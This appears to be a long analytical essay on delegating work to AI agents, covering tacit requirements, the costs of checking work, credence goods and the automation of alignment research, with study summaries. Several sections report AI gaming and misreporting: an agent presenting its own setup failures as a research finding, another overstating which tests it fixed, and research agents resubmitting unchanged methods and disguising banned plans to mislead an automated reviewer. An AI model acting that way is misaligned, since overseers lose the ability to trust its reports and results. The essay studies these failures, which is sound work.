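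Only some of the rejections involved tacit requirements. The maintainers rejected some patches that did not fix the problem or broke other code, ordinary faults that the tests had missed. They rejected others for code quality, for example because the code was verbose or did not follow the project's standards. Some of those standards may be written down where the agent could have read them, but others probably exist only in the maintainers' habits.

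The human patches suggest that those habits are not entirely consistent. The projects had accepted all 47, yet the maintainers would have sent back about a third. The standard may have changed, or different maintainers may apply it differently, so an agent may have no fixed rule to learn.

The agents were also at a disadvantage to human contributors because they got one attempt and no feedback, so METR does not conclude that they were incapable of writing acceptable patches. As OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out, these problem descriptions come from projects in which maintainers and contributors often discussed a change at length. The agents had to work from the original description without any later discussion.

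The models date from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the acceptance rates are outdated. The newest, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, improved on Claude 4 Opus mainly in code quality, which suggests that developers can train models to meet more of these standards.

### Requirements that an agent could discover

*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested whether agents meet requirements that people would expect them to work out for themselves. It used 205 scenarios set on a phone simulated by a language model, and the agent could inspect files and settings before acting. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to delete old documents to free up space, but would obviously not want it to delete active projects or files that have no backup. In another, the user asks it to forward a project's emails, which contain internal comments about pricing, to a new supplier.

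In February 2026 the best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, met all the requirements in 48.3% of the scenarios. That figure is dated, and it doesn't estimate how often agents fail in ordinary use. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept a scenario only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one passed, which excluded the scenarios that all those models passed.

Unlike the forbidden tools in *AM-BENCH*, these requirements were discoverable, for example by checking whether a file had a backup. Two independent experts also had to agree that each requirement was reasonable, so the requirements were expectations that most people share. An agent that passes has shown that it can inspect its environment and apply common sense, but not that it knows the habits of a particular office.

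### Epoch AI's tests of its own work

Epoch AI's tests come closer to showing whether agents can learn those habits. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and Google account and about as much context as a new employee would get, but only one attempt per task and no human help.

The models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at picking up patterns from examples or using judgement. One task was to design a graphic in Epoch's style, given many examples. Claude Fable 5.1 produced a chart too cluttered to communicate effectively, whereas an Epoch designer made a simple one. The model could have inferred from the examples how much to leave out, but it did not.

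In another task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their text limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A researcher might call this a lack of judgement, though it may also be an ordinary technical mistake.

Hong and colleagues argue that work that meets 65% of the criteria still fails, because Epoch would reject or revise it if an employee submitted it. But the range of tasks that agents can do acceptably is growing. Hong and colleagues removed one basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 now usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch has partly automated that step.

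In November, Hong found that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of general capabilities. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt, and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

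That preference makes the problem harder to fix. An agent that recognizes the designer's chart as better could revise its own cluttered draft until it improves, but one that prefers the cluttered version has no reason to change it, and asking it to check its work against the house style may achieve little.

### Can an agent build common ground?

Clients can give agents an office's files, a memory of earlier jobs and examples of good work, all of which a new employee would use to learn how the office works.

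Giving an agent access to files helps most with requirements that somebody wrote down but left out of the brief. An agent can read a style guide or ten years of meeting notes faster than any employee, but the files won't contain knowledge that people kept in their heads, as FINANCE's staff did.

Even recorded knowledge can be hard to use if it is scattered. *Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of working out employees' official start dates after a merger. The calculation may be trivial, but the answer could depend on a handbook, the merger agreement, a benefits administrator and former employees. Some sources may conflict, and others may be confidential. The agent needs to know which source the company trusts, and an experienced colleague may never have had to explain that.

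Tests of AI models seldom include such problems. Barres and colleagues examined 522 prominent benchmarks and found that only 118 (23%) claimed to cover any of six features of work in organisations, such as scattered information or divided authority. Almost none covered working with colleagues. High scores on the other 404 benchmarks are therefore weak evidence of how well an agent would handle these features of work in a company.

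Common ground also requires the client to know what the agent knows, and file access alone doesn't provide this. The client may not know which documents the agent has read, or whether it considers them current. The client then has to repeat things the agent already knows or risk assuming knowledge it lacks. It would help if the agent reported which house rules it applied and where it found them.

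Memory could turn a correction into a lasting rule. If a manager tells an agent not to schedule meetings with the two rival directors back to back, the agent can save a note and follow it the next time. This suits requirements that are discovered only when somebody breaks them, because the client suffers each mistake only once. But the note is text, so it will help less with standards that people can't put into words. It can also be wrong. If the manager rejects one chart for having too many colours, the agent might record that the company dislikes colour.

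Examples can convey some requirements that are hard to put into words. In the study by Spangher and colleagues, training on past decisions captured preferences that written criteria had missed. But for software changes, the training used tens of thousands of decisions, while a marketing department may have 50 old campaigns and no record of why it rejected the alternatives. Epoch's designers provided many examples, and the model still produced a cluttered chart. A few examples in a brief are probably much less effective than training on a large archive, though better models may need fewer examples.

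Before relying on an agent, a client can test whether it has picked up the client's standard. The client could take 20 old pieces of work, half accepted and half rejected, show the agent ten with their verdicts, and ask it to predict the verdicts on the other ten. Random guessing would get nine or more right only about 1% of the time. Since models may prefer their own output, the client should include some of the agent's work among the ten it has to predict. A good result would show that the agent can recognise acceptable work, though it might still be unable to produce it.

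Unlike the mixed teams that Srikanth and Puranam studied, a client using an AI agent can impose its procedures and tools without months of negotiation, because the agent has no working methods of its own to replace. The agent may still ignore them, as some agents in METR's study apparently ignored the projects' standards.

The outsourcing record also suggests that someone has to tell the agent what the rest of the organisation leaves unsaid. Suppliers paid for people at the client's site to watch the client's staff at work, notice requirements they had not stated and pass them on. An agent has no such colleagues unless the client assigns an employee to do this, and the cost of delegating the work should include that employee's time.

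## The cost of checking delegated work

A client who delegates a job has to check that the result is right, by monitoring the work in progress or verifying the finished product. Residual loss is the harm done by errors that get past both checks. Suppose a charity pays a firm to prepare its annual accounts. The treasurer monitors the work by phoning the accountant every week and verifies it by comparing the draft with the bank statements. If a wrong figure still reaches the tax office, the fine is a residual loss.

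*Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) introduced residual loss as one of three parts of agency costs, which arise when a principal delegates decisions to an agent in the economic sense. The other two are the principal's spending on monitoring and the agent's spending on bonding, which means guaranteeing that the agent won't harm the principal or will pay if it does, as when an accountant buys insurance against mistakes.

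Jensen and Meckling use "monitoring" more broadly than this, to include budget limits, pay schemes and operating rules. They trace residual loss to conflicts of interest, but a wrong figure costs the charity the same whether the accountant was lazy or misread a receipt, so the same calculation applies to honest mistakes. Jensen and Meckling add that it is usually impossible to guarantee ideal decisions at no cost. A sensible client therefore aims for the lowest total cost, which may mean accepting some errors.

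### When delegation pays

Delegation pays when specifying, checking, expected rework and expected loss from missed errors together cost less than doing the work.

Suppose a job would take the client 8 hours, including losses from the client's own mistakes. If the client delegates it, specifying the job takes 1 hour and checking the result takes 2. The chance of a serious error in the delivered work is 0.2, and the client's detection rate, the share of errors its checks catch, is 0.7. Fixing a caught error takes 1 hour, and the client loses the equivalent of 60 hours from a missed one.

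| | Calculation | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Specifying | | 1.00 |
| Checking | | 2.00 |
| Expected rework | 0.2 × 0.7 × 1 | 0.14 |
| Expected loss from missed errors | 0.2 × 0.3 × 60 | 3.60 |
| Total | | 6.74 |

Delegating saves the client 1.26 hours, so it saves money only if the fee is less than the cost of that time. An AI agent's fee may well be that low. A human supplier who also needs 8 hours would have to charge less than 16% of the client's own hourly cost.

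More than half of the total comes from errors that nobody catches, so the result depends heavily on the detection rate. If *d* is the detection rate, the client breaks even when

3 + 0.2*d* + 12(1 − *d*) = 8

which gives *d* = 7 ÷ 11.8, or about 0.59. A client who catches only half the errors spends 9.1 hours on average and would do better to keep the job. With no checking at all, the average is 13 hours. Checking can also take too long. At a detection rate of 0.7, the saving disappears once the check takes more than about 3 hours and 15 minutes.

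Experience can mislead a client. Each job has only a 6% chance of containing an error that the client misses. After ten jobs, there is a 54% chance that the client has missed no errors, and it may conclude that it can stop checking. The detection rate is also the hardest number to estimate, because the client doesn't see the errors it misses.

### How outsourcing clients checked work

Clients of outside suppliers have mostly relied on four kinds of check, including milestones and acceptance tests. With milestones, the client pays in instalments as the supplier delivers parts of the work, and so sees some of it early. In an acceptance test, the client might run last month's payroll on a new system and compare the payslips with those from the old one.

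A process certificate shows that an outside auditor found that a supplier follows documented procedures. It costs the client nothing per job, but a supplier can follow every procedure and still deliver the wrong thing. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) makes a similar point about ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI. Anthropic and OpenAI are both certified under it, but the audit checks whether management processes exist, not whether staff understand what they are building.

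The client can also repeat some of the work and compare the results, as FINANCE did on FRONTEND. This is a thorough check, but repeating all the work would cancel out the savings from delegating it.

Checking some work properly takes almost as much effort as doing it. *Determinants Of Output Quality In Offshore Outsourcing Of Services* gives the example of an offshore supplier writing a report on a possible merger for a financial firm. The firm has to do almost as much work as the supplier did to establish that the report's style and substance meet its in-house standards. In the 8-hour example, a 7-hour check would use up the entire saving before counting any errors. Managers told the researchers that quantitative work was easier to inspect than work involving persuasion, interpretation or judgement, and that the quality of easily inspected work was usually acceptable.

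Clients tend to begin with the simpler checks. *Portfolios of Control in Outsourced Software Development Projects* found that clients in five projects relied mainly on controls over results, especially at the start. They often added controls over the supplier's methods later, after the project had run into trouble.

### Which controls helped

*Control in Internal and Outsourced Software Projects* (Tiwana and Keil, 2009) compared 57 outsourced projects with 79 internal ones. Managers attempted more control over the outsourced projects, but attempting more control was associated with better performance only in the internal ones. Tiwana and Keil distinguish between the control a client attempts and the control it achieves. Clients attempt more control when they fear what a supplier might do, but achieving it takes information and working relationships that they may lack. For example, a manager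 may be unable to tell whether the progress in a weekly report is real.

The result may also be due to clients adding controls when a project is already going badly, as in the five cases. Heavily controlled projects would then look worse even if the controls helped. A survey taken at one moment can't easily separate the two explanations.

Other studies found benefits, though often only in combination with something else. *The Role of Organizational Controls and Boundary Spanning in Software Development Outsourcing* examined 96 Indian projects. The supplier's formal controls over its own developers worked significantly better when people also shared knowledge between client and supplier. A collaborative culture improved quality but reduced efficiency. Srivastava and Teo (2012) studied 160 offshore projects by Indian suppliers in *Contract Performance in Offshore Systems Development*. They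 found that specific contracts improved cost and quality more when the parties also used what they call mechanistic governance, roughly control through formal procedures. A detailed contract is presumably more useful when somebody regularly checks the work against it.

Evidence from offshore services favours monitoring work while it is being done. *Determinants Of Output Quality In Offshore Outsourcing Of Services* tracked 196 processes at 13 firms quarterly for 18 months. In preliminary results, quality was higher when clients followed the work through shared computer systems, and when they placed their own managers at the supplier's site. Liu (2006), in *Offshore outsourcing of services*, found that real-time monitoring by the client improved quality far more than the supplier's own monitoring did, and that the difference grew as the work became harder to reduce to written rules. Jayanty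 (2006), in *Studies in process quality, risk and governance in offshore outsourcing of services*, also reported that real-time monitoring greatly reduced shirking and similar problems. The three studies are similar enough in subject and method that they may share some data, so they are weaker evidence than three unrelated surveys.

Liu's result makes sense if a client can recognise a mistake that it couldn't have described in advance. A claims manager who sees a clerk misjudge a case can correct the clerk before they repeat the mistake in a hundred others. An acceptance test at the end might miss all hundred, because nobody thought to test for that mistake.

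### Review when AI writes the code

A client can record everything an AI agent does at almost no cost, but somebody still has to read the record or the result. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to code review at a software company that set out to double its output with AI. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked for twice as many merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues normally review before merging it into the product.

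He et al. followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-authored. Total pull requests more than tripled, but the number of reviewers grew only by half, so the load per reviewer doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
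|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Almost all of the decline was in reviews with comments. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. This pattern suggests that reviewers had a fixed amount of attention and approved the rest more quickly, although an approval without comment may still follow a careful reading.

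Quality did not visibly suffer. The share of changes that developers later undid fell slightly, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. AI reviewers may have caught as much as people had, the code may have contained fewer errors, or more errors may have gone unnoticed. Developers undo a change only after somebody finds a serious fault in it, and a fault in a rarely used function may stay hidden for years. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they can't rule out slower damage.

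The company was also unusually well suited to AI, with no limits on spending and many new projects. In code bases created before 2022, the gain was small and statistically uncertain. Monthly spending on the main AI tool rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. These figures exclude reviewers' time, and AI-authored changes took about 20% longer than comparable ones to go from first human review to merging.

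Bodkin and colleagues found a similar decline in review in leading open-source AI projects, where people wrote fewer review comments per line as the amount of code grew. They argue that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before the work becomes too difficult for experts to understand. They propose that independent auditors select some contributions and ask the people responsible to explain them without AI help. If those people can't, work on the contribution stops until they can. Sampling reduces the amount of checking, but people can understand work thoroughly and still overlook an error in it.

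### Asking the agent for evidence

A client might check faster if the agent delivered evidence along with the work. *Software Delegation Contracts* (Schmalbach, 2026) tested this in June with ten small programming tasks and two Claude models, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. In each run, the agent received either an ordinary request, like one a colleague might write, or a "delegation contract" that set out the goal, the files it could change, the commands it could run, the evidence it had to supply and the criteria for accepting the work.

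All 64 runs passed hidden tests, and no agent changed a file it shouldn't have. The contracts therefore could not make the work more correct, but they did change what the agents reported. The share of reports that listed the changed files with reasons rose from 7% with an ordinary request to 93% with a contract, and the share that mentioned known limitations rose from zero to 80%. The agents described remaining risks in all four extra runs that specifically required it, and in no others. In 30 matched pairs of runs, reviewers rated the evidence higher under the contract in 22 and lower in none.

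The contracts increased the agents' token use by 13% and their running time by 38%, which was only about 13 seconds on tasks this small. The added reading time for the client may be a bigger burden, because the reports more than doubled in length, from 769 to 1,661 characters on average. The extra text would probably take a person over half a minute to read, so it is worthwhile only if it saves at least that much checking time.

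The experiment can't show whether it does, because all the reviewers were AI models and Schmalbach did not measure how long reviewing took. A report can also be wrong. One agent wrote that it had fixed four failing tests when only two had been failing. Its code was correct, but a client who read such reports instead of checking the work would be trusting the agent's own account of it.

### Pull requests that maintainers reject

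Sometimes the person who delegates work leaves the checking to somebody else. Anyone with an AI agent can send a pull request to an open-source project they don't know, and the volunteers who maintain the project then have to decide whether the change is any good.

Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 popular projects for pull requests that maintainers had labelled as "slop", meaning low-quality AI output. They found 1,786, in 76 projects. The monthly count rose from 62 in January 2026 to 335 in July. Maintainers or their bots closed nearly all of these pull requests, and 97.9% were closed without being merged, half of those within about six hours. The 97.9% figure does not estimate how often projects reject AI-written code in general, because the sample includes only pull requests that maintainers had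 already labelled as slop. Two projects also account for about 42% of the sample.

Maintainers gave no reason for rejecting the work in 439 cases. When they gave one, they most often cited a breach of the project's AI policy (141 cases), changes that made no sense (122) or work that looked AI-generated (117). They rejected 67 for lack of evidence that the author had verified the change, and 64 because the fix was wrong.

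Many of these reasons are quick to check. A maintainer can see in seconds that an author ignored the template or opened an account yesterday, but finding out whether a fix works may take an hour. Rejecting work for these reasons saves that hour but will sometimes throw out good work. Only 4.1% of the authors protested, although an author who had spent five minutes on a change would have little reason to argue.

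Submitters send maintainers so much AI work because they only have to write a short prompt and pay the agent's fee, while the maintainers check the work and suffer the loss from any error they miss. A firm can create the same problem internally by rewarding employees for the amount of AI work they produce while other employees review it.

### Checking only where it pays

A client can also use a quick look to decide which work to check fully. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) models a client that pays an AI provider according to the quality of its output. The client can't see which model the provider runs, so the provider may use a cheaper one. The client first gets a rough signal at no cost, such as the length of an answer. Depending on that signal, it either pays straight away or buys a more accurate evaluation and pays according to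 the result.

The cost of inspection can wipe out the value of delegating. In one example, a provider can run a poor model, which costs nothing and produces nothing of value, or a good model, which costs 1 and produces work worth 2. If the client could trust the provider to run the good model, the two would gain 1 between them. But suppose the information the client gets for free doesn't help it tell which model was run, and a proper inspection costs 1. To get the good model, the client must spend 1 on inspecting and pay the provider 1, which leaves no gain. If the client doesn't inspect, the provider runs the poor model and the client again gains nothing.

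Inspecting at random could reduce the cost. In theory, a client could inspect one job in a million and promise an enormous payment if it passes, so that inspection costs almost nothing. Saig and colleagues regard this as unrealistic and consider two restrictions. Either the payment after an inspection can't exceed the payment without one, or the client can't commit in advance to how often it will inspect. Under either restriction, the option to inspect at random can still help the client and never hurts it. In their experiments with question answering and code generation, adaptive contracts, which use the first signal to decide whether to inspect, did better than contracts that made that decision without it.

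Payments won't stop a model from making an honest mistake. But the idea of letting a cheap signal decide where to spend effort works for mistakes too. Return to the 8-hour job, and suppose that a 15-minute look raises suspicion about 80% of faulty deliveries and 20% of good ones. The client then does the 2-hour check only on suspicious work, which is 32% of the total. The best policy depends on what a missed error costs:

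| Cost of a missed error | Never check | Full check only if suspicious | Always do the full check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 2.0 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| 20 hours | 5.0 | 3.8 | 4.3 |
| 60 hours | 13.0 | 7.3 | 6.7 |

With these numbers, the client should skip checking if it would lose less than about 9 hours to a missed error, and check everything if it would lose more than about 41. In between, the quick look is worthwhile. A company that applies the same review to an internal memo and a change to its payment system is probably wasting effort on the memo or taking too much risk with the payment change.

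### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In 2025, missed errors in a report embarrassed both the consulting firm Deloitte and its client, the Australian Department of Employment and Workplace Relations. The department had paid Deloitte about 440,000 Australian dollars to review the computer system behind its penalties for welfare recipients, and it published the report in July. Christopher Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher in health and welfare law, found up to 20 errors in it, including references to nonexistent academic works and an invented quotation from a court judgment.

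Rudge became suspicious when he saw a book attributed to a colleague at the university. He had never heard of it, and its title was outside her field. In October the department published a corrected version, which disclosed that Deloitte had used a generative AI system. Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee. The department said the review's substance and recommendations had not changed.

Deloitte and the department could each have caught the errors before publication. Deloitte used the AI system to produce work that it then supplied to the department, and each organisation may have assumed that the checking had happened earlier. Checking the references would not have taken long. At three minutes per reference, a report with 100 references would take five hours. Finding the errors did not require a legal scholar, although Rudge's knowledge of the field let him spot one almost at once.

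Genuine references would not have shown that the analysis was sound. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Reading Is Not Using*, tested whether AI models that find a fact in a long financial document also use it in their judgements. They inserted a paragraph about a specific risk, such as a large settlement payment, into company filings and asked for an investment judgement. In a short filing of 2,000 tokens, the paragraph raised their main model's probability of recommending a sale by 3.2 percentage points. When they padded the filing with unrelated text to 128,000 tokens, the effect was indistinguishable from random variation. The model could still state the facts correctly for all twelve companies when asked directly.

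A client who checked that model's quotations would therefore find them accurate and might wrongly trust the recommendation. More capable models kept the effect at greater lengths, but Liu and Liu found no evidence that they were immune. Placing a short, structured summary of the risk just before the decision raised the effect to 8.5 points. The experiment also suggests a better check, which is to remove an important fact, rerun the analysis and see whether the conclusion changes. Few clients would pay a consulting firm to write its report twice, but rerunning an AI agent costs little.

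### Using a second AI as the checker

A client who doesn't have time to check an AI's work can ask another AI to check it. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher who wrote that staff had little choice but to have one copy of the model Astra read another's output. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI already reviewed more pull requests than people did.

If an AI check takes six minutes of the client's time instead of two hours and still catches 70% of errors, the 8-hour job takes 4.84 hours instead of 6.74. The shorter check also lowers the break-even detection rate from 59% to 43%.

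An AI checker may catch far fewer errors in another AI's work than its general ability suggests. An agent usually fixes the mistakes it recognises before delivering its work, so those that remain are disproportionately ones it can't recognise. A second copy of the same model was trained on the same data, so it is likely to miss many of them too. If the checker catches 70% of errors in general but only 30% of those the first agent leaves behind, the job takes about 9.6 hours, and the client would have spent less time doing it alone.

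Adding more copies of a checker helps only with errors that the copies don't share. Three checkers that each catch 70% of errors would together catch 97% if their misses were independent, but still only 70% if they all missed the same errors. Schmalbach used three copies of Sonnet 4.6 to review each piece of work, and one of them blamed a piece for a fault that belonged to another task. Taking the median score removed the effect of that mistake, but it could not have removed a preference that all three shared. Schmalbach warns that the reviewers may have favored the agents' style because they came from the same model family. This is a realistic concern, since the models in Epoch AI's tests preferred their own output to better human work.

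Models also make the same errors when they lack the same information, even if they come from different companies. If the hospital's brief gives the wrong holiday rate, a checker with the same brief will confirm it. The client should therefore give the checker a source the first agent did not have, in this case the wage agreement, or use a different kind of check, such as running the program on real payslips.

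A client can estimate a checker's detection rate by planting errors and counting how many the checker finds. Schmalbach used a similar method on tasks that asked agents to write new tests. He broke the program on purpose and required the new tests to fail. The estimate needs a fair number of planted errors. A checker that finds 14 out of 20 has a measured rate of 0.7, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.85, a range that includes the 0.59 a two-hour check needs to break even. Finding 56 out of 80 would just about rule out a rate below 0.59. The planted errors should also come from mistakes that agents made in earlier jobs, because invented ones may be much easier to spot.

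## Work whose quality the buyer cannot judge

Checking more of the work helps a client catch more errors only if the client can recognise them. Suppose a small firm pays a consultant to secure its computer network. A year without a break-in may mean that the network is secure, or only that nobody tried to get in. If somebody does break in, the consultant can truthfully say that well-protected networks are sometimes broken into too.

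### Credence goods

Economists call a service a credence good if the buyer can't judge its quality even after using it. The term comes from Darby and Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), which added to an earlier classification by Phillip Nelson. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) summarises Nelson's classification. Buyers already know the characteristics of ordinary goods, such as petrol. They can inspect search goods, such as clothes, before paying. They discover the quality of experience goods, such as wine, by consuming them.

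The outcome of a credence good tells the buyer little about the quality of the work. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* (Emons, 1997) gives the example of a mechanic who replaces brake shoes too early. The new shoes work just as they would have if the old ones had been faulty. A bad outcome can also mislead the buyer, because a wisdom tooth may start to hurt even though it was in perfect condition at the last check-up.

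A credence good differs from work that is just slow to check. The financial firm took a long time to check the offshore merger report, but it knew what a good report looked like, so it could catch more errors by spending more hours. The small firm could study its consultant's report for a month and still not notice a missing safeguard. Under the delegation rule, that time adds to the cost without reducing the expected loss.

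Whether work is a credence good can depend on the client. A bank with its own security engineers, for example, could test the consultant's network by attacking it.

Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020) trace the problem to the seller typically knowing what the customer needs when the customer doesn't. Often the customer can't verify afterwards what they received, either. In *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) describe how customers may therefore worry about paying for a service the expert never provided or receiving unnecessary treatment. The consultant might bill the firm for tests nobody ran, or sell it a firewall it didn't need. Most of this economic research is about fraud, but the firm has just as much trouble judging the work of an honest consultant who isn't very good.

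### Reputation, second opinions and liability

Clients who can't judge the work often rely on the supplier's reputation. This works when earlier clients could judge the part that matters. Indian software firms, for example, could earn a reputation for controlling costs because their clients saw the bills. But a security consultant's earlier clients know that he was punctual and explained things clearly, and that nothing bad has happened yet, but not whether his work made them more secure.

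Competition doesn't solve the problem either. *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020) models a market in which customers differ in patience and in the cost of searching for another supplier, and finds that it has no equilibrium without fraud.

Liability looks more promising. *The information paradox in a monopolist's credence goods market* (2021) reports that, in earlier theoretical work, a market with a single expert is efficient and free of fraud if the expert is liable for insufficient treatment. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter found in a laboratory experiment that liability had a large effect on efficiency, while letting sellers build a reputation had little effect.

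Liability deters inadequate work only if somebody can show that the work was inadequate. That is easy when a car still won't start after a repair, but much harder with strategic advice. Suppose a supplier can save 10,000 by doing inadequate work and would owe 100,000 if anyone found out. Liability deters the supplier only if the chance of discovery is above 10%. Deloitte refunded part of its fee to the Australian government only after Rudge, who was not involved in the contract, noticed the errors.

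A client can also pay for a second opinion from an expert who won't get the follow-up work and so has less reason to recommend too much of it. The opinion's value depends on how often experts are right. Suppose two experts each choose the better of two plans 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They will agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), and when they agree they will be right 94% of the time. If each is right only 62% of the time, they will agree 53% of the time, and their shared choice will be right 73% of the time. If both learned the same mistaken theory, their agreement is much weaker evidence that they are right.

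### Wentworth's argument about alignment research

Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what people intend. *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do* says that the main plan of many AI companies is to automate AI safety research. The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues against relying on such a plan in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*.

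Wentworth begins with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some of them in green ink and some in transparent. The expert tries to explain that nobody can do this, and the client concludes that it is possible in principle. Wentworth thinks this is what happens by default when people outsource thinking that they couldn't do themselves. Applied to an AI developer, the argument runs roughly as follows:

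1. The developer wants to hand over alignment research because it doesn't know how to solve the problem.
2. A client that doesn't understand a problem can't specify it. It may ask for something impossible, or both sides may think they have understood each other when neither has.
3. Such a client can't pick a good supplier, because it can't tell an expert from someone who only sounds like one.
4. It can't recognise a good answer, so a supplier can succeed by delivering something that looks right and hides its flaws.
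5. The developer is therefore likely to receive a bad answer and not know it.

This problem can arise even when the AI is honest. A well-meaning expert may ignore the confused parts of a request, do what seems most likely to be right, and still misjudge what the client wanted. Wentworth expects the client's ignorance to be the main bottleneck in outsourcing this kind of work. If so, people could delegate more alignment research as they came to understand the subject better.

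The first premise is the easiest to dispute, because ignorance is a matter of degree. A developer may have no idea how to align a far more capable system and still know how to test whether today's model lies under pressure. The developer could safely delegate that testing even if the argument is right about aligning the more capable system.

### Judging, testing and dividing the work

One objection to Wentworth is that judging a result is often much easier than producing it. Companies regularly buy expert work they couldn't do themselves, often with good results, and a homeowner who couldn't design a boiler can tell whether the house is warm.

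The homeowner is buying an experience good, whose quality can be judged after use, but some questions about alignment are closer to a debate in which both sides sound reasonable. *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do* describes how confused people were in 2021 about whether Eliezer Yudkowsky or Paul Christiano, two well-known alignment researchers, was right about how fast AI would take off. If an AI's research reads like one side of that debate, people may find its points sensible without knowing whether they are correct.

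A developer could also establish an AI agent's track record by testing it on a hundred problems with known answers, and trust it on new problems only if it does well. This addresses the problem of choosing a supplier, provided that skill on the test problems carries over to the new ones. It may not, just as a mechanic who is excellent at changing tyres may be poor at diagnosing engines.

Dividing the work into parts lets the client check more of it. For example, a proposal to make a model honest might include a program, an experiment and an argument that the result will hold for future models. The client can test the program and repeat the experiment but cannot check the argument in the same way, and the argument may matter most.

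The philosopher Joe Carlsmith combines these replies into a plan. In a 2025 talk, *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, he is most optimistic about automating research that people can evaluate through experiments and formal methods. He expects the results to help automate conceptual alignment research, where neither is available. For instance, experiments might show how to train a model to point out weaknesses in its own arguments, and researchers could then use that model on questions they can't test.

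In his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith takes some comfort from the fact that AI's work is hard to evaluate in other fields too. This difficulty can slow the automation of research into more capable AI, and companies will work hard to solve it wherever it costs them money. But he cautions that errors in other fields may do less harm, and that the solutions may arrive too late if AI starts to improve very quickly.

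*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that even if no AI sabotages automated alignment research, the research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. Developers would then be confident that a system was safe when it wasn't. If the research failed to produce a solution, they would at least know that they didn't have one.

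### Alignment failures that benchmarks can score

Some alignment research is already easy to score, because public benchmarks measure how often a model deceives, for example, or gives in to a user's mistaken belief. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gave ten such failures to AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8. Five agents at a time had up to 48 hours to reduce one failure in a small open model. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, received a score and tried again.

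Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. A method that raised a model from 40 to 70 out of 100 would close half the gap. They combined the scores from three to five benchmarks using a geometric mean, which falls to zero if the model fails to improve on any one of them. They rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's general abilities, and they kept one benchmark hidden from the agents.

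On the hidden benchmark, the agents' top-ranked method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. Twenty-eight researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety, also spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. After an average of 6.4 hours, the agents' best method outscored the best human idea on all seven. The agents cost about $4 an hour and the researchers $150.

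The comparison favours the agents because they could revise their methods after seeing a score, while the researchers had one attempt. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so some of its lead was probably luck. But starting the agents from a researcher's idea didn't improve their results, which suggests they didn't need much help once somebody had defined the problem.

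People had done the hardest judging in advance, when they decided which failures to study and how to measure them. Those choices mattered because improvements didn't generalise when the agents worked towards a single benchmark. Agents have no score to work towards if a failure is new or nobody has thought of it, and failures that appear only after days of work would be slow and expensive to measure.

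Some agents cheated even when there was a clear score. An AI monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%, and may have missed other cases. In 26 of the 39, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. In eight, it tried to mislead the automated reviewer, for example by disguising a plan that the rules banned. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its failure, and Chen and colleagues excluded them all from the reported results.

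### Research proposals that only experts can judge

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can decide which experiments are worth running. The study used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 proposals for AI safety research. Ten safety researchers then scored them from 1 to 5, first alone and again after discussing their disagreements in pairs.

Two researchers' first opinions about which proposal was better matched only 53% of the time, when chance alone would give 50%, so a client who asked one of them for a quick second opinion would have learned little. Agreement rose to 68% among the judgements they were most confident about after the discussion. If one proposal in each pair really was better and the researchers' mistakes were independent, each researcher was right 62% of the time in the first case and 80% in the second, as in the two cases in the earlier calculation.

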